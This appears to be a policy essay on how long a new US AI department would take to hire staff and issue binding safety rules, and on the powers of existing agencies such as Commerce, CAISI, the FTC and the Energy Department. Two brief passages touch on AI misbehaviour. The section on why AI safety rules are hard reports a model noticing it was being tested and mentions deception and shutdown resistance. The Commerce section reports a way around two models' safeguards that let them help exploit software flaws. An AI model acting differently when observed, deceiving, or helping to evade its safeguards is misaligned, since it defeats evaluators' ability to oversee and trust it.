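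The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is the most encouraging case. It began in April 2023 as a task force with £100 million. When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair that June, the responsible ministry had one full-time researcher working on frontier AI. By February 2024 the institute had about two dozen technical researchers and was testing companies' models. By May it had more than 30, including some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It offered salaries of up to about £145,000 (around $185,000 at the time), so money can't have been the main attraction. The prime minister's support and a chair whom researchers already knew seem to have mattered more.

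In its first year, the institute therefore gained two or three technical researchers a month. That is quick for hiring people with such rare skills, but slow for a department that needs hundreds. The institute also has an easier job than the department would, because it only tests models. Companies give it access voluntarily, and it can't issue binding rules or stop a release. It could begin useful work with 20 people because no company had to wait for its approval.

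The European Union's AI Office regulates AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set it up in early 2024 and opened it in June, mostly with people who already worked at the Commission. The plan was for about 140 employees, and by 2025 the office had roughly 125. Some of them fund research or help companies adopt AI, so the group that oversees the most advanced models is much smaller.

The EU gave its AI Office time to grow. The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the office could not fine companies for breaking them until August 2026, more than two years after it opened. Companies could keep building models during that time, whereas under the Sanders–Casar pause they would have to wait for a similar period.

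### How long it would take to hire 500 people

A simple formula shows how hiring speed and departures together determine the size of the staff. Suppose a department brings in its first employees after L months and then hires h people every month, while a fraction a of the existing staff leaves each month. The staff then grows by h − aS a month, where S is its current size. Solving this gives the number of employees t months after the founding law:

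S(t) = (h/a)(1 − e^(−a(t−L)))

The formula applies from month L onward, and e is about 2.718. For example, if L = 4 months, h = 25 hires a month and a = 1.5%, then h/a is about 1,667, the staff size at which departures would equal hires. The department would reach 500 employees when the expression in the outer parentheses equals 0.3, which happens 23.8 months after the first hires, or about 28 months after the law. If nobody left, it would take 20 months of hiring plus the initial 4, or 24 months.

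If the department hires half as fast, at 12.5 people a month, it would need about 65 months to reach 500 employees, well over twice as long. With 400 employees it would lose six a month, so nearly half of its new hires would replace people who had left. At fewer than 7.5 hires a month, it would never reach 500.

| Hires per month | Months to 100 employees | Months to 500 employees | Months to 500 if nobody leaves |
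|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 15 | 14 |
| 25 | 8 | 28 | 24 |
| 12.5 | 13 | 65 | 44 |

These inputs are all invented, but the hiring record gives some idea of how realistic they are. A lag of four months is a little longer than the average time to hire, and the Tech Force took about five months to bring in its first ten people. Losing 1.5% of staff a month adds up to about 17% a year. The agencies in GAO's survey lost 17.6% in 2025, but that was an exceptionally bad year, so a popular new department might lose fewer, though one that relied on two-year fellows would lose more.

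The hiring rate of 25 people a month is the most doubtful input. It is easy enough to reach if it includes lawyers, accountants and office managers, and the CFPB planned to hire faster. If all 25 were AI specialists, the department would be hiring them faster than the whole federal government did in 2023–24, and about ten times as fast as the UK institute added technical researchers in its first year.

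The formula also treats the pace of hiring as constant, whereas the Tech Force started slowly and then sped up. It counts every employee as equally useful from the first day, but a department with 500 employees could still be short of the 50 or so who can judge a training plan.

The time needed to reach 100 employees depends mostly on the initial lag and the hiring rate, and hardly at all on departures. Even at the slow rate, the department would have 100 people in about a year. If it hired lawyers, economists and a few technical experts first, it could have a team writing rules long before it had enough people to review models.

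## How long it takes to write a binding rule

A department with its first hundred employees could start drafting rules within about a year of the founding law. Each draft then has to go through an economic analysis, two White House reviews, public comment and a waiting period before it becomes binding. Companies can also ask a court to strike down the rule. Important federal rules usually take two to four years.

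### From first draft to legal force

Suppose the department wants to require every developer to test its models for the ability to help design a biological weapon, and to stop training if a model fails. Before proposing this rule, the staff must collect evidence that the danger is real, that the test detects it, and that companies can run the test. Courts require this evidence on record so that officials can't impose large costs on a hunch. Agency officials interviewed for GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) said that this early work has no fixed length and is sometimes a major part of the work of writing a rule.

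Economists must also estimate an important rule's costs and benefits by comparing the world with the rule to the world without it. Companies are normally free to act until a rule exists, so the rule costs them money and makes the public safer. A pause that lasted until the rules were out would reverse this result. Without the rule, nobody would be training large models, so even a strict rule would count as a huge gain for the industry and an added danger for everyone else. The department could add a second comparison, with a world that has neither a pause nor a rule, but it would probably have to argue with the White House about which comparison to use.

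The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews important rules before an agency proposes them and again before it makes them final. During these reviews, other agencies can object, and the president's staff can check that the rule fits his policies. OIRA's reviews led to changes in 10 of the 12 rules it reviewed in GAO's 2009 sample, including changes to the text of the regulation itself in five.

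OIRA normally has 90 days to review a rule, which it can extend. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes an analysis of 150 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules, which found hardly any link between White House review and how long a rule took. But Farber and O'Connell (2014) describe food safety rules that OIRA held for a year.

An executive order that Trump signed in January 2025 requires agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one, and a new department would have none to repeal. The order exempts national security rules, and the White House can exempt others, but it would be safer for Congress to exempt the department's rules in its founding law.

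The department then publishes its proposal and invites comments, usually for about 60 days. People who know the subject can point out mistakes before the rule binds anyone. Answering the comments takes longer than collecting them, because the department must respond to every significant point and a court may later read the answers. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) reports that the National Park Service used nearly 6,000 words to summarize and answer comments on a 1986 rule about signs and structures in Lafayette Park. If an agency changes a rule in a way nobody could have foreseen from the proposal, it must ask for comments again.

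After the second White House review, the department publishes the final rule. A major rule, generally one that affects the economy by at least $100 million a year, normally can't take effect for another 60 days. Congress can use that time to consider a resolution canceling the rule. The president can veto the resolution, but if it becomes law, the department can't issue a similar rule without new legislation.

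Because of this waiting period, the Sanders–Casar pause could end two months before the department's rules took effect, if it ended when the department "promulgated" them, as in Roll Call's account. During those two months, only the charter requirement would restrict companies.

Companies and advocacy groups can sue once the rule is final. The court checks whether the agency stayed within its statute, followed the procedure and gave sensible reasons. A lawsuit doesn't automatically suspend the rule, but a judge can suspend it while the case goes on. Losing in court can delay a rule by years. After courts twice ruled against its first benzene standards, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) took seven years to issue a permanent one, according to GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012).

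### How long rules have taken

GAO's 2009 study examined 16 important rules that agencies finished between January 2006 and May 2008. They took just over four years on average, counting from when the agency thought it had started. Two very slow Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules raise that average, and the median is about 3.4 years. Roughly 60% of the total time passed before the agencies proposed a rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission's four rules averaged just over a year, and the FDA's four averaged seven years. GAO picked the rules at random, but from only a few agencies, and it warned that they don't represent federal rules in general.

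One of the 16, the Federal Aviation Administration's rule on private human spaceflight, dealt with a new industry and took less than two years to write. The job was fairly easy because Congress had mostly barred the agency from regulating passengers' safety, so much of the rule was about telling passengers the risks. An AI rule that only required disclosure might go as quickly.

The advocacy group Public Citizen calculated a lower average of about two and a half years for economically significant rules, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). EPA took almost four years. Public Citizen started counting when a rule first appeared on the government's published agenda, which can be well after work begins.

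OSHA is the usual example of slow rulemaking. GAO found that the 58 significant standards it issued from 1981 to 2010 took an average of seven years and nine months, and one on scaffolds took 19 years. The fastest, which took 15 months, set or updated exposure limits for more than 400 air contaminants at once. A federal court threw it out because OSHA hadn't shown that each limit was needed. OSHA also rushed the last stage of its ergonomics standard, finishing it a year after the proposal by assigning nearly 50 people instead of the usual five, and Congress canceled it. These are the only two of the 58 standards that GAO lists as wholly invalidated. Two cases can't prove that haste was the cause, but they should worry anyone planning to regulate AI in a year.

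OSHA probably takes longer to write a rule than an AI department would, though. Courts hold it to a stricter standard of proof than most agencies, and it has to show that a rule is feasible in every industry it affects. The Mine Safety and Health Administration is a better comparison for a frontier AI regulator. It deals with one industry and inspects every mine at least twice a year, so its staff already know much of what they need when they start on a rule. An AI department with inspectors inside a handful of companies would eventually have the same advantage, but not for its first rules.

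Legal scholars have argued since the 1990s that presidents, Congress and the courts have added so many requirements to rulemaking that it has "ossified." Yackee and Yackee tested this claim on Interior Department rules from 1950 to 1990. Up to 1975, the department finished about 90% of its rules within a year of proposing them. After that, it finished about 65% within a year and 90% within two years. Yackee and Yackee still considered two years tolerable and thought the evidence for a serious problem was weak.

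They measure only from the proposal, which leaves out the longest part of the work in GAO's sample. *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, a reply from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, cites the many specialists on particular agencies who do see a serious problem. Both sides may be right about different rules. In the Interior data, the Fish and Wildlife Service finished almost all its ordinary rules within a year of proposal, but fewer than 60% of its rules on endangered species. The first AI safety rules would be more like the endangered species rules, which need scientific evidence and draw opposition.

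On this record, a first AI safety rule might go roughly as follows under the ordinary procedure.

| Step | Fast (months) | Slow (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence, draft and cost-benefit analysis | 6 | 18 |
| White House review of the proposal | 1 | 4 |
| Public comments | 2 | 3 |
| Answering comments and revising | 4 | 12 |
| White House review of the final rule | 1 | 4 |
| Waiting period | 2 | 2 |
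| Total | 16 | 43 |

These times are guesses, and they exclude delays from lawsuits. The fast column applies if the White House is supportive and the staff knows from the start what it wants to require.

### Whether a deadline helps

Congress could set the department a deadline, but *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) found that deadlines speed agencies up only modestly. *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025) notes that agencies in the earlier paper's data finished an average of 386 days late, and 508 days late for significant actions. It also cites a GAO count in which EPA was late on 256 of 338 actions required by the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990.

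Nine of OSHA's 58 standards had time frames set by Congress or a court, and these took about half as long as the others. For at least three of the nine, Congress had also waived some of the usual procedure, so the deadlines don't explain all of the difference.

A deadline also makes it more likely that the agency will write the rule at all, which is far from certain. Yackee and Yackee (2016), in *From Legislation to Regulation*, matched four decades of statutes with the rules that followed and found that agencies used only about 40% of their authorizations to regulate. Although agencies ignored a sizable minority of clear orders, they acted more often when Congress ordered a rule instead of just allowing one, and when it set procedural demands such as deadlines. The AI bill should therefore require specific rules by name.

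An agency that misses its deadline keeps the power to write the rule. Open Casebook notes that Justice Antonin Scalia's contrary view didn't prevail. Usually, someone sues and a judge sets a new date. The FDA missed several deadlines in a 2011 food safety law, a court ordered it in 2013 to follow a schedule, and it issued the main rules in 2015 and 2016. If the statute has no deadline, the plaintiff has to meet a much vaguer test by showing that the agency failed to act "within a reasonable time," which the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* describes as the default. Under a pause, idle AI companies would be the obvious plaintiffs, and they would badly want a deadline in the law.

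Congress sometimes adds a "hammer," a penalty that takes effect if the agency is late. In 1990 it provided that the FDA's proposed rules on nutrition labels would automatically become final if the FDA missed its deadline. Wu suggests instead rewarding an agency that issues a rule on time by having courts review the rule more leniently. Wu thinks this would work best for an agency that wants to do what Congress asked but lacks resources. The reward would be risky for a rule that ends a pause, because a department under pressure from companies losing billions might quickly issue a weak rule, and a court would be less able to stop it.

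### Shortcuts, and what courts think of them

An agency may skip the proposal and the comments if it has "good cause" to find them impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It then usually issues an interim final rule and invites comments after the rule takes effect. For uncontroversial matters, an agency can issue a direct final rule, but it must withdraw the rule if anyone objects, so this option would be useless for AI.

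GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) reviewed 116 major interim final rules from January 2013 to January 2025 and found that agencies cited good cause for 71% of them. Many were responses to COVID-19. In years without a pandemic, agencies issued a total of two to ten major rules a year without a prior proposal.

Courts accept good cause in real emergencies but rarely otherwise. In January 2022 the Supreme Court let the government require vaccination at hospitals that take federal money, although the health department had skipped advance comments. In 2012 a federal appeals court struck down an interim EPA rule that would have helped Navistar, a truck maker whose engines failed a pollution standard. EPA said Navistar might otherwise have to stop selling some of its engines, but the judges did not consider one company's trouble an emergency.

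That is a problem for a department whose rules would end a pause. While the pause holds, nobody is lawfully building the dangerous systems, so it is hard to argue that the public can't wait for a comment period. The main harm from waiting falls on the companies, as it did on Navistar. A court might take the harm more seriously if it hit the whole economy, but the department would be better off with explicit permission from Congress to skip the comment period.

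OSHA's experience with emergency standards is also discouraging. It can issue one immediately if workers face "grave danger," but has to replace it with a permanent standard within six months. It issued nine between 1971 and 1983, and courts blocked five of them at least in part. In the asbestos case, OSHA calculated that six months of stricter limits would eventually prevent at least 80 deaths. The court found the projection too uncertain, even though asbestos was known to be deadly. Estimates of the danger from advanced AI are far more uncertain. OSHA tried again during the pandemic with a vaccination-or-testing standard for large employers. The Supreme Court blocked it on the same day it allowed the hospital rule, on the ground that Congress had not given OSHA that much power.

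Another way to save time is to adopt standards that already exist. When OSHA was new, Congress gave it two years to turn voluntary industry standards into binding ones without public comment. OSHA adopted a large batch within weeks of opening. GAO reports that most of those standards have not changed since, despite decades of new technology. Some were silly to begin with, and OSHA repealed more than 900 provisions in 1978. Federal appeals courts also refused to enforce provisions in which OSHA had changed the industry's "should" to "shall," because Congress had let OSHA skip public comment only for standards it adopted unchanged.

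Much of the existing writing on AI safety would also be hard to enforce as a binding rule. The risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology is full of suggestions, and companies' own safety policies leave the companies to judge whether they have complied. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific, and most of the leading American developers have signed at least its safety chapter. A department short of time could reasonably start from that code.

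The most dependable shortcut is an exemption in the statute, since courts generally respect one that Congress writes clearly. In March 2020, Congress told the Small Business Administration to write rules for its pandemic loan program without the usual notice, and the agency issued the first one in six days. Fewer people sue to stop a rule that hands out money, though. An AI law could exempt a first set of interim rules but make them expire after, say, 18 months, so the department would still have to go through public comment.

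The department could also issue orders to individual companies. Courts usually let agencies choose between general rules and case-by-case decisions, and orders suit an industry with few companies. By early 2002, months after the September 11 attacks, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had ordered every operating nuclear plant to tighten security, but it didn't finish the corresponding rule until 2009. An AI department could similarly write its safety requirements into each company's charter. But if the exit condition calls for promulgated rules, even good orders might not end the pause.

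### Vague mandates after *Loper Bright*

For 40 years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, under a 1984 decision known as *Chevron*. In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may find the agency's view persuasive.

Judges could disagree about much of the language in the Sanders–Casar bill. For example, it bans systems with traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Suppose the department issues a rule under which a model has such a trait if it can do half the work of an AI researcher. A developer sues, and the judge concludes that the statute covers only a model that can do all of it. The rule would probably have survived under *Chevron*, but under *Loper Bright* the developer wins and the department has to start over.

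Congress can avoid much of this. The Court said in *Loper Bright* that a statute may still give an agency discretion, for instance by telling it to define a term or to set "appropriate" limits. Judges then check that the agency stayed within the boundaries of that discretion and reasoned sensibly. A clause directing the secretary to define precursor traits by rule would give the department much more discretion than the bare phrase "could lead to." Adding that one sentence to the bill could save a year or two in court.

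### California's privacy agency missed its first deadline

A survey of 1,460 agency leaders in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (Yackee and Yackee, 2025) suggests that state agencies write rules fairly quickly, but a new agency may take longer. In November 2020, California voters created the California Privacy Protection Agency and gave it until July 1, 2022 to adopt rules on about 15 topics. The agency had guaranteed funding of $10 million a year, and no president could block its work.

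The agency had to be built from scratch, though. Officials appointed the first board members in March 2021, and the executive director arrived that October, less than nine months before the final rules were due. The agency published its formal proposal on July 8, 2022, a week after that deadline. California's rule-checking office approved the first set of rules on March 29, 2023, almost nine months late.

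That set left out the hardest topics: cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decision-making. Automated decision-making is the closest of the three to AI, and businesses fought over it for years. The agency eventually narrowed the rules to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions. The rules received approval in September 2025, more than three years after the deadline and nearly five years after the vote.

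The delay also led to a lawsuit. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that voters had meant businesses to have a full year between the final rules and enforcement, and a trial judge agreed in June 2023. An appeals court reversed that decision in February 2024, but the agency couldn't enforce its new rules for the seven months in between. The state's older privacy rules stayed in force and companies kept operating. Under a pause with similar terms, companies would have waited until 2025 for the rules on automated decisions.

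This is a closer precedent for an AI department than the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had the Federal Reserve's proposals to start from.

### Letting AI write the rules

AI can speed up the writing. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Transportation Department planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. A presenter told staff Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work, and the department hoped to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. The department's general counsel said the rules only needed to be good enough.

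In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, used AI to look for regulations to repeal. The Washington Post reported that its tool had processed more than 1,000 sections of housing regulations in under two weeks, and that employees had found errors, including misreadings of the law. Sorting public comments is a safer use of AI. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, part of the Energy Department, has built CommentNEPA, a tool that groups public comments on environmental reviews by topic.

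Using AI to draft a rule in an afternoon would not make it binding much sooner, because writing the text is not the main source of delay. In the fast schedule above, the reviews, comment period and waiting period take six of the 16 months, and AI can't shorten the comment or waiting periods. It might cut the other ten months to six, for a total of a year, and those six would mostly go to experiments, meetings with companies and arguments among officials about how much risk to accept. A model could list the options, but somebody with legal authority would still have to choose one and defend it.

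AI also makes comments easier to write. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fake. Most of the fakes were easy to group because they repeated the same text. A company could now submit thousands of long comments that each make a slightly different technical point, and a court might strike down the rule if the department overlooked a good point.

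The department would also have to decide whose AI to use for drafting, which is awkward because the best models belong to the companies it would regulate. If OpenAI's model drafted the rules for OpenAI, opponents could use that against the rules, even if the draft was excellent. An open-weight model run on the department's own computers would look better, but the strongest ones are Chinese.

### What makes AI safety rules harder than most

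When OSHA limits benzene, an inspector can measure how much is in the air with a trusted instrument. No comparable instrument exists for deception or for a model's tendency to resist shutdown. Evaluators give the model tasks and watch what it does, and different tasks can give different results. A model may also detect that it is being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that during safety tests, its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model sometimes wrote that it was being tested. If the department required a developer to pass such a test, the developer's lawyers would ask how often dangerous models pass it and safe ones fail, which nobody currently knows.

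The department could avoid this problem by regulating the company's practices instead of the model itself. It could require written safety plans, outside reviewers and prompt reports of accidents. Such rules are quicker to write and easier to defend in court. But compliance with them shows much less about whether a particular model is safe, so it would be a weak reason to end a pause.

AI also changes quickly, and even on the fast schedule, a test that was up to date in the first draft would be more than a year old when the rule took effect. If the department put a better test into the final rule, it might have to ask for comments again. It could instead keep the rule general and describe the test in guidance, which it can revise at any time. But guidance can't bind anyone, and in 2000 a federal appeals court threw out EPA guidance on pollution monitoring because the agency was treating it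 as binding. Congress could allow a short procedure for updating only the tests, perhaps with two weeks for comments.

The department would also need evidence, most of which the AI companies hold. OSHA has a milder version of this problem. Its researchers generally visit workplaces only when employers let them in, and designing a survey and getting White House approval for it takes at least a year. During a pause, AI companies would be eager to help because they would want the rules finished, but they would be most eager to share evidence that made their models look safe. The department should have the power from its first day to demand the rest.

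Even if an AI department had the evidence for a rule, it might not be able to publish that evidence. Since the 1970s, courts have required agencies to publish the technical studies behind a proposed rule so that people can criticize them. The department's best study might contain a company's trade secrets or explain how a model helped someone get further with a pathogen. Publishing it would expose the secrets or help others misuse the model. But if the department withheld the study, outsiders couldn't check it, and a judge might strike down the rule for that reason alone.

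## What existing agencies could do sooner

A new department might need two years or more to issue its first binding safety rule. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used its existing staff and legal powers to take two of the world's most capable AI models off the market in a day. This gives people who would rather rely on existing agencies a real example, but Commerce moved that fast partly because it published no standard, heard no objections first and stretched a law that Congress wrote for other purposes.

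### How Commerce withdrew two models

The models were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had just released. Another American company then told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Without the safeguards, the models would help users find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weakness was minor and that other companies' models shared it.

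The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods and technologies need an export license. It can also use a private "is-informed" letter to notify a single company that a particular export now needs one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly, usually to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

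Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported his stated worry that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone.

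The following Monday, Anthropic's technical staff were at the Commerce Department to negotiate. On June 26, Lutnick let approved organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he mentions Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026).

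The episode took less time than the government needs to hire one engineer. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the bureau hadn't consulted the departments that normally review export licenses. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said no such review was required. The 2018 export control law also exempts most of the bureau's work from notice and comment, so BIS could probably issue a general rule much faster than other agencies.

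The bureau has several hundred employees and wants to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. But most of its staff know about licenses, sanctions and smuggling. When a congresswoman asked Kessler whether the bureau had analyzed the models itself, he said that job belonged to CAISI, the government's AI testing center.

Export controls also can't pause AI development within the United States. They restrict who may receive a technology, so an American company could still train a larger model in Texas. They could slow the work, because AI companies employ many foreign researchers, who might need licenses to handle the model. But the company could assign the work to citizens and permanent residents, and it could use the finished model to speed up its own research.

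It is also doubtful that Commerce had the power to act as it did in June. Someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer but not the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this exchange an export is "a considerable stretch." BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software isn't an export. Congress is considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that it doesn't have that power yet.

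Commerce's best reply is probably distillation, in which a rival puts huge numbers of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. Access does leak some of the technology this way. The Harvard essay answers that showing a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export under the rules, even though an expert could laboriously work out the source code from it. Lutnick's letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, which is an odd basis for excluding Canadian civilians.

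A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued over the letter on June 23, a week before the controls ended. Anthropic chose to negotiate, but a developer that expected to win in court might sue instead, and the government's fastest tool could then fail when officials most needed it.

### Licensing without published standards

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it started with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The administration approved a broad launch in early July, although the executive order behind the voluntary testing arrangement had disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

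*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article for the legal site Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system." Conner had argued this at length in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026). In his view, no single step creates a licensing system, but the steps together do, because a developer that has watched Anthropic lose its products can't treat the government's next request as optional. Kessler told Congress much the same, noting that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process.

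The label fits because OpenAI showed its model to the government, waited for approval and then released it, as a company does under a licensing law. The main difference is that a drug company can look up what the FDA wants from a clinical trial, while AI developers and the public have no published standard for how safe a model must be. According to Conner, it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered and who had access to it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the advocacy group Protect Democracy to get information about the framework.

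Secrecy makes favoritism easy. Conner imagines officials letting the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election while the Democratic committee waits. He has no evidence that this has happened. But Anthropic had been in a legal fight with the Defense Department since February, so it was hard for outsiders to tell whether Commerce was worried about hacking or wanted to punish a company the administration disliked. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticized the order for not being based on a formal test or agreed threshold.

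Conner accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Kessler told the House committee he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security." That may be true of chip smuggling, where publishing the criteria helps smugglers avoid them. But a developer can fix a model before release only if it knows what the government will object to.

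The administration has since moved toward self-regulation. In early October Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI). The force has no statutory authority (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It is supposed to carry out an accord with six frontier developers, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards (Daws 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

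An industry body could start quickly, since the companies already employ the experts and could easily afford to fund it. The usual American model is FINRA, the private organization that polices stockbrokers. But the law requires most brokers to join FINRA, and a federal commission oversees its rules. A voluntary AI body would have no federal oversight, and a developer that disliked a standard could leave.

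### CAISI can test a model but can't stop it

CAISI has some of the government's best AI experts, and it appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June order, but the results seem to have had little influence. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet secretaries and business leaders, and no one in the government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, and it can't demand access to a model, delay a release or fine anyone.

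CAISI is also tiny. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. IFP, a think tank, puts CAISI's budget that year at about $15 million, including money from a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer puts it at more than a sixth, probably because Transformer counts the loan and ABC News does not. The loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026, so CAISI is presumably back to about $10 million a year under the current stopgap funding.

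IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that price, $10 million would pay for 28 people and no computing. IFP thinks CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI plan assigns to it, or $26 million for a minimal version. Trump has requested $27 million in his fiscal 2027 budget. Even the $84 million would pay only for testing, monitoring and standards. Reviewing training plans and granting charters would cost extra.

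CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been filling in. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its test results, which prompted questions from Senator Budd's office (2026).

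By October CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that coordination with Commerce had gone badly. ABC News found that some people hoped being closer to the president would bring the center more money and attention, while others feared the center would soften its findings to please the industry. Both could happen. The more immediate problem for anyone planning to build a regulator around CAISI is that the center may lose these officials to the White House.

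In late June the House Science Committee took a small step to protect the center by unanimously approving H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire.

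Transformer gives a more procedural reason for the low figure. House rules bar a bill from authorizing more than the Appropriations Committee's ceiling, which was $20 million for CAISI. An authorization only permits Congress to spend the money later. The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish, and it orders a study of whether the center should move or get more authority. Until Congress acted on that study, developers could still ignore the center.

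### The FTC and the Energy Department

The Federal Trade Commission can sue a developer that deceives consumers or treats them unfairly. If a company advertised that it tested every model for dangerous abilities and then skipped the tests, the commission would have a good case for deception. Unfairness is harder to prove, because the commission has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial harm, that consumers can't reasonably avoid it, and that the benefits don't outweigh it.

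The Federal Trade Commission can issue severe orders. In 2021 it made Everalbum, which ran a photo app, delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. But such cases usually take many months, and the commission generally can't fine a company for a first offense under its main statute. It also has to follow an unusually slow procedure to write rules about unfair or deceptive practices, so it would be a poor choice for writing AI safety rules quickly.

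The Federal Trade Commission's most useful power for now is that it can order companies to answer detailed questions even when it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, about chatbots that act as companions to children. It could already ask frontier developers how large their next training runs will be and what their safety tests have found. The commission has more than 1,000 employees, including plenty of lawyers who could draft these orders, and a budget of roughly $400 million, but it has few people who could evaluate the answers.

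The Energy Department has those people, at least for some dangers. Its national laboratories design nuclear weapons and run some of the world's fastest computers, and its specialists have worked with AI companies since 2024 to test whether models reveal nuclear secrets. Its budget is around $50 billion, several thousand times CAISI's. The department has lost many of its own employees since 2025, but contractors run most of the laboratories and employ most of the scientists.

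The department lacks authority over the companies, which take part in its tests by agreement. The Atomic Energy Act offers one narrow exception, because it treats nuclear weapon designs as secret even when a private person works them out. In 1979 the government used the act to persuade a judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case six months later, after another publication had printed similar information. The government could conceivably seek a similar order against a developer whose model explained bomb design, but not against one whose model deceived its operators.

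None of the four agencies can lawfully order a developer to stop a training run because the model might be dangerous. BIS can restrict foreigners' access, the FTC can demand answers, and CAISI and the Energy Department can run tests if the developer agrees. Congress would have to grant the power to stop a run, but it could do so without creating a department.

### Two bills that would use existing departments

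Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in July. Most of the work would go to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give this official 180 days from enactment to issue rules on what a developer's safety plan must contain, how private organizations can get a license to assess the biggest developers, and which changes to a model or a safety plan count as major. All of these rules would require notice and comment.

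The deadline is unrealistic because even a fast schedule for a first AI safety rule takes about 16 months, and the under secretary would have to find an office and a staff before starting. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary without Senate confirmation, which could save about five months. But the bill creates the post in one line of its definitions, with no section establishing the office and apparently no appropriation or special hiring power for it. An earlier draft from the same sponsors gave much of this work to CAISI, along with $100 million a year and the power to pay experts above the usual federal scale.

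The bill would also stop states from passing new laws on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports, so a slow start could leave developers with neither new state laws nor finished federal rules for a year or two.

Some of the bill's requirements could take effect without waiting for the new office. Within a year of enactment, large developers would have to publish a safety plan, follow it and hire an outside auditor, even if the under secretary had issued no rules. A developer counts as large if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, earned more than $50 million over three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI in that time. Writing duties into the statute saves time because companies can start to comply while the regulator is still setting up.

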